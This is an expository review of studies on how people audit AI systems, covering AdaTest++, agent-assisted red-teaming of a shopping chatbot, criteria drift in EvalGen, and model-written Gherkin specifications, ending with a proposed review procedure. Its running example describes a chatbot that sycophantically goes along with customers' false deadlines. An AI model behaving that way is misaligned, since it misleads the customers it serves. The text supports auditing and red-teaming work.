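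The best evidence that descriptions help people correct an AI comes from how participants did on two similar species of woodpecker. Those who saw only the AI's answers did worse than those who had no AI, because they trusted the answers. Adding descriptions removed this loss. The evidence that descriptions also make people rely more on the AI elsewhere is weaker. On the 20 ordinary reviews, the AI's answers raised accuracy by roughly 14 points without descriptions and 20 points with them, but the difference between the two gains wasn't significant.

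On the hard reviews, the warning didn't help, probably because participants didn't know whether to override the AI. Yet each review was either genuine or fake, so always choosing the opposite of the AI's answer would have been right four times out of five in one group and three out of five in the other. A description may therefore need to include explicit advice, such as "The AI is usually wrong about these reviews, so choose the other answer."

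The descriptions also made no significant difference to how much participants trusted the AI or how helpful they found it, so a survey of these opinions alone would have missed the effect seen with the woodpeckers.

### Suggestions that steer the search

Cabrera and colleagues' participants only had to use a description, whereas an auditor first has to find out whether it is true. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) built AdaTest++ for this kind of search, and describe it in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*. It extends AdaTest, in which a language model suggests new tests similar to those the auditor already has. They criticise earlier tools of this kind because the auditor supplies the first ideas but the suggestions then direct the search, and because the auditor can't tell what standard of similarity the model uses. Their objection is to the design, and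 their user study didn't measure how often these problems occur.

AdaTest++ gives the auditor more control. The auditor can ask for particular tests in ordinary language, and a tree of topics shows how many tests the target has passed and failed in each. The tool also offers request templates based on how six experienced researchers worked. One researcher found that a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive or negative, had labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and suspected that it goes wrong whenever good news comes first. With a template, an auditor can ask the model for many sentences of that form to check this suspicion.

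Six practitioners from a technology company used AdaTest++ for half an hour each. Three audited a commercial sentiment classifier and found an average of 28 failures each, while the other three audited a question-answering bot and averaged 20. The model had written the tests that revealed 80% of the failures in the first task and 64% in the second. Since nobody worked without AdaTest++'s new features, the study doesn't show how much those features helped.

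When the practitioners explored the bot freely, they relied mostly on their own experience at first. One asked it simple sums because a child's maths textbook was lying nearby. Later, the suggestions gave them new ideas, as when the bot wrongly answered a question about the legal drinking age in Texas. GPT-3 both suggested questions and powered the bot that answered them. The practitioners judged the answers, so GPT-3 couldn't mark its own mistakes as correct, but it could fail to suggest questions that would have exposed them.

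The practitioners also tended to look for evidence that confirmed their suspicions. One asked for sentences showing bias against Mormons but not for neutral sentences about Mormons. Without the neutral ones, an auditor can't tell whether the classifier reacts to the hostile wording or to the mention of Mormons. Two others, who suspected that the bot was bad at arithmetic, didn't save the questions it got right. If a bot answers 90 of 100 sums correctly and the auditor saves only the other ten, it will look as if the bot can't do arithmetic at all.

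### Who does what in an audit

Park and colleagues designed a whole audit around the question of which tasks to give to a model. They worked out the division in 15 meetings with three practitioners from online retail:

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Think of test messages | An agent suggests them, and the auditor uses, edits or ignores them |
| Read the replies and decide what to try next | The auditor alone |
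| Identify failures | An agent (the Detector) flags them, and the auditor confirms or dismisses each one |
| Write the report | An agent drafts it, and the auditor edits and submits it |
| Combine the reports | An agent alone |
| Decide which findings matter | A practitioner alone |

In the main experiment, 71 students on one university course looked for failures in a shopping chatbot. Most had never tried to make an AI misbehave. Each spent 12 minutes with the agents and 12 minutes without them, and about half used the agents first. On average, 4.0% of test messages produced a failure without the agents and 14.2% did with them. Thirty students did better with the agents, six did worse, and 35 had no success either way.

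The students themselves decided what counted as a failure, so the increase may have come from better test messages prompted by the agents, or from the Detector's flags making students readier to call a reply a failure. Even the messages that students wrote themselves succeeded more often when the agents were available, at 12.9% compared with 4.4%. Students may have learned from the suggestions, or they may have set a lower bar for failure. Park and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose that experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved the agents.

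Suggestions for test messages had mixed effects. Students tried an average of 3.3 kinds of attack with them and 2.5 without. In the survey, 24 students said the suggestions had led them to attacks they might not have thought of. Six described anchoring, in which an early suggestion limits what a person considers afterwards. One of them noticed that their messages had begun to imitate the agent's style. As a group, the students tried every kind of attack even without help, so the suggestions mainly spread existing tactics to more people. If many auditors relied on the same agent for months, their searches might become more alike, but the study was too short to show this.

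Students changed the agents' finished assessments much less. The Detector flagged a failure in 275 of 310 cases, and the student's report gave the same failure category in 264 (96%) of these. Students submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports without edits. One student who compared the two ways of working said of the assisted reports, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

The 96% probably overstates students' agreement with the Detector. They counted only 51 of the 310 messages as successful, so they apparently didn't accept most of its flags as real failures, even though its categories stayed in their reports. An unedited report can also be correct, and students with 12 minutes in a classroom had little reason to polish one. But Park and colleagues had no one check the drafts independently. The chatbot, the Detector and the agent that wrote the drafts all ran on Gemini 2.5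 models and may have shared some errors. If a student submits a draft containing such an error without reading it, a reader of the report will take the error for a human finding.

Park and colleagues distinguish between help that gives people material to think about, such as a test message, and help that does part of the thinking for them, such as a verdict. A behaviour description is closer to a verdict, because it already contains a judgement about what a set of outputs has in common. Auditors who receive a finished list of descriptions may therefore treat it much as the students treated the drafted reports.

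### Criteria that change during grading

Even an auditor who reads everything carefully may not apply the same standard throughout. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this in nine practitioners using their tool, EvalGen. In EvalGen, GPT-4 suggests criteria for good output, such as a certain length or tone, and the user edits them. A model then writes several checks for each criterion, either as short programs or as instructions for a judge model. Meanwhile, the user marks sample outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match these marks.

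The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but their criteria changed as they graded. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. It happened even when people graded some outputs before writing down any criteria, and some people went back and changed earlier grades. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written a complete list in advance.

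Suppose the shop's auditor grades 100 conversations for whether the chatbot goes along with a false deadline. In the first 50, the chatbot sometimes replies "I'll see what I can do", and the auditor marks this as acceptable. Later the auditor notices that such conversations usually end in a refund, and starts marking the reply as a failure. If six of the early conversations contain that reply, a judge that applies the new definition throughout will appear to raise six false alarms, because the auditor's early labels still follow the old definition.

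Human labels like these can change as the auditor refines the definition, so the auditor should settle the definition and regrade the early conversations before using the labels to correct a judge's error rate. The final test should then use new conversations, because the auditor has adjusted the definition to fit these 100.

An auditor who changes the criteria may be improving them after coming to understand the behaviour better, or may be anchored by a model's suggestion they have just read. Readers can't tell which from the grades alone, so auditors should note when and why they changed a definition.

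AdaTest++ has a third label, "Not sure", for tests where the auditor's criteria are unsettled. The label moves these tests to a separate folder, where the auditor can review them together. The practitioners who audited the question-answering bot gave this label to about 13% of the tests they saved. One was the bot's claim that the Alps are the most popular place for a skiing holiday. Rastogi and colleagues attribute many of these cases to questions so open that the auditors had no clear standard for an acceptable answer.

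### Clear specifications that are wrong

People can rate a text consistently and still miss what matters. *From Law to Gherkin* (Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot, 2025) studied behavioural specifications for software, which state how a program must respond rather than how a language model tends to behave. The review process is similar because in both cases a model writes the draft and people decide whether it is good enough.

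Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each turned 30 food-safety provisions into Gherkin, a format that names a starting condition, an event and the required result. Ten students with software training rated 12 specifications each, so every specification had two raters. Ratings used a five-level scale, with 120 ratings per criterion:

| Criterion | Ratings in the top two levels |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 100% |
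| Relevance to the provision | 95% |
| Completeness | 94% |
| One purpose per scenario | 93% |
| Time saved | 92% |

The students also answered yes or no to whether each specification could work in practice, and judged three of the 60 implausible. One of these was based on a rule that inspectors must determine the quantity of a packaged liquid as if it were at 20 °C. In the model's version, the liquid must actually be at 20 °C, and the software displays a warning and blocks the measurement if it isn't. The sensible reading is that the inspector measures the liquid at its current temperature and calculates what its volume would be at 20 °C. Both raters called this specification implausible, but their clarity ratings for it were in the top two levels, like every other clarity rating in the study.

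For each of the other two implausible specifications, only one of the two raters raised the problem. If the raters were right, this is what we would expect if there were four implausible specifications and each rater noticed half of them. Both raters would catch one, only one rater would catch each of two others, and neither would catch the fourth. The numbers are far too small for a reliable estimate, but they are a reason to have more than one person read each draft.

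Hassani and colleagues report no statistically reliable differences between the raters in each pair. Their test checks whether one rater is consistently more generous than the other. Two raters could therefore disagree about many specifications and still show no reliable difference, if their disagreements went in opposite directions and cancelled out.

The written comments were more critical than the scores. Of 105 comments, 64 pointed out a possible problem. Sixteen mentioned irrelevant or invented content, and 21 mentioned that clauses or entire requirements were missing. For example, one model-written specification omitted the words "Imported by" or "Imported for", which a provision requires in English and French on the labels of certain foreign foods. Hassani and colleagues consider omissions the most serious risk, because software can pass every test in an incomplete specification and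 still break the law. Reviewers are more likely to notice invented details, since they expect models to produce them.

The students could find omissions by comparing the specification with a short legal text. The shop's auditor would have to compare a description with thousands of conversations, so omissions would be much harder to find.

An auditor can judge whether a description is clear by reading it, but has to check the system's outputs to find out whether it is true. For example, "The chatbot refuses every return after 30 days" is clear, but it is false if the chatbot accepts even one late return. Clarity helps auditors because a clear description is easier to disprove. But an auditor who averages scores for clarity, relevance and accuracy may give a high mark to a false description.

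### A review procedure for auditors

These findings suggest a review procedure that makes it harder to accept a plausible model-written description without reading it. None of the five studies tested the whole procedure, and most of its steps have only indirect support.

Before looking at the describer's list, the shop's auditor would read perhaps 40 conversations and write down some hypotheses and a working definition of each suspected behaviour. This should reduce anchoring, and it records what the auditor thought before seeing any suggestions. The practitioners who explored the question-answering bot worked in roughly this order without being told to. But no study compared auditors who started from their own ideas to those who started from a model's. The order may also suit beginners less well, since some of the students got started only because of the suggestions. An auditor who has no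 ideas after 40 conversations should probably open the list.

For each description on the list, the auditor would then look at counterexamples as well as supporting cases. If the description is "The chatbot agrees with customers who are wrong about deadlines", the auditor needs to see conversations in which the chatbot corrected such customers. In the shop's case, these would show that the chatbot mostly corrects customers who claim too short a deadline. Rastogi and colleagues observed that people often don't look for counterexamples unprompted, and they recommend designing tools to help. They didn't test whether showing counterexamples leads to better conclusions, though an auditor would probably need them to find the limits of a behaviour.

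Next, the auditor would use the description to predict outputs that neither the auditor nor the describer has seen. Predicting single replies doesn't work well for a behaviour that occurs less than half the time. The shop's chatbot goes along with about 36% of claims to a longer deadline, so the best guess for any one conversation is that it will give the correct deadline, with or without the description. The auditor should instead predict how often the behaviour will occur in different groups. For 50 new conversations with a longer claimed deadline and 50 with a shorter one, good predictions would be that the chatbot goes along with the claim in about 18 and 2 of them, respectively. A colleague who hasn't read the description also predicts both counts, and if the colleague's predictions are just as accurate, the description hasn't improved the auditor's.

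Researchers have often run such tests with models as the readers, but none of the five studies asked people to predict a chatbot's replies from a description. The nearest evidence is Cabrera and colleagues' woodpecker result, where true descriptions led to better decisions on new cases. It doesn't show that the same exercise would expose a false description, although a false one should at least produce bad predictions.

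Finally, the auditor would keep the rejected descriptions and the reasons for rejecting them. Without these, a reader can't tell whether five accepted descriptions were all that the describer proposed or the best of 200. Someone may also need to reconsider a rejected description if the definition changes. Park and colleagues built a dashboard that keeps both judgements when the auditor and the Detector disagree. They also recommend recording which parts of a report an agent wrote, what the auditor changed, and which versions of the target and the agents were in use. Without the version records, someone could attribute a drop in failures after an update to a better chatbot when it came from a changed Detector.

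The case for keeping records is based on interviews with four practitioners, who wanted to rerun successful attacks after a fix and compare the results. Nobody has tested whether records lead to better decisions, but they allow a simple check on the auditor. If the auditor accepts 48 of 50 descriptions, the list may be very good, or the auditor may not be checking it. The organisation can find out by adding five descriptions it knows to be false, without telling the auditor. If the auditor accepts four of them, someone else should review the list again.
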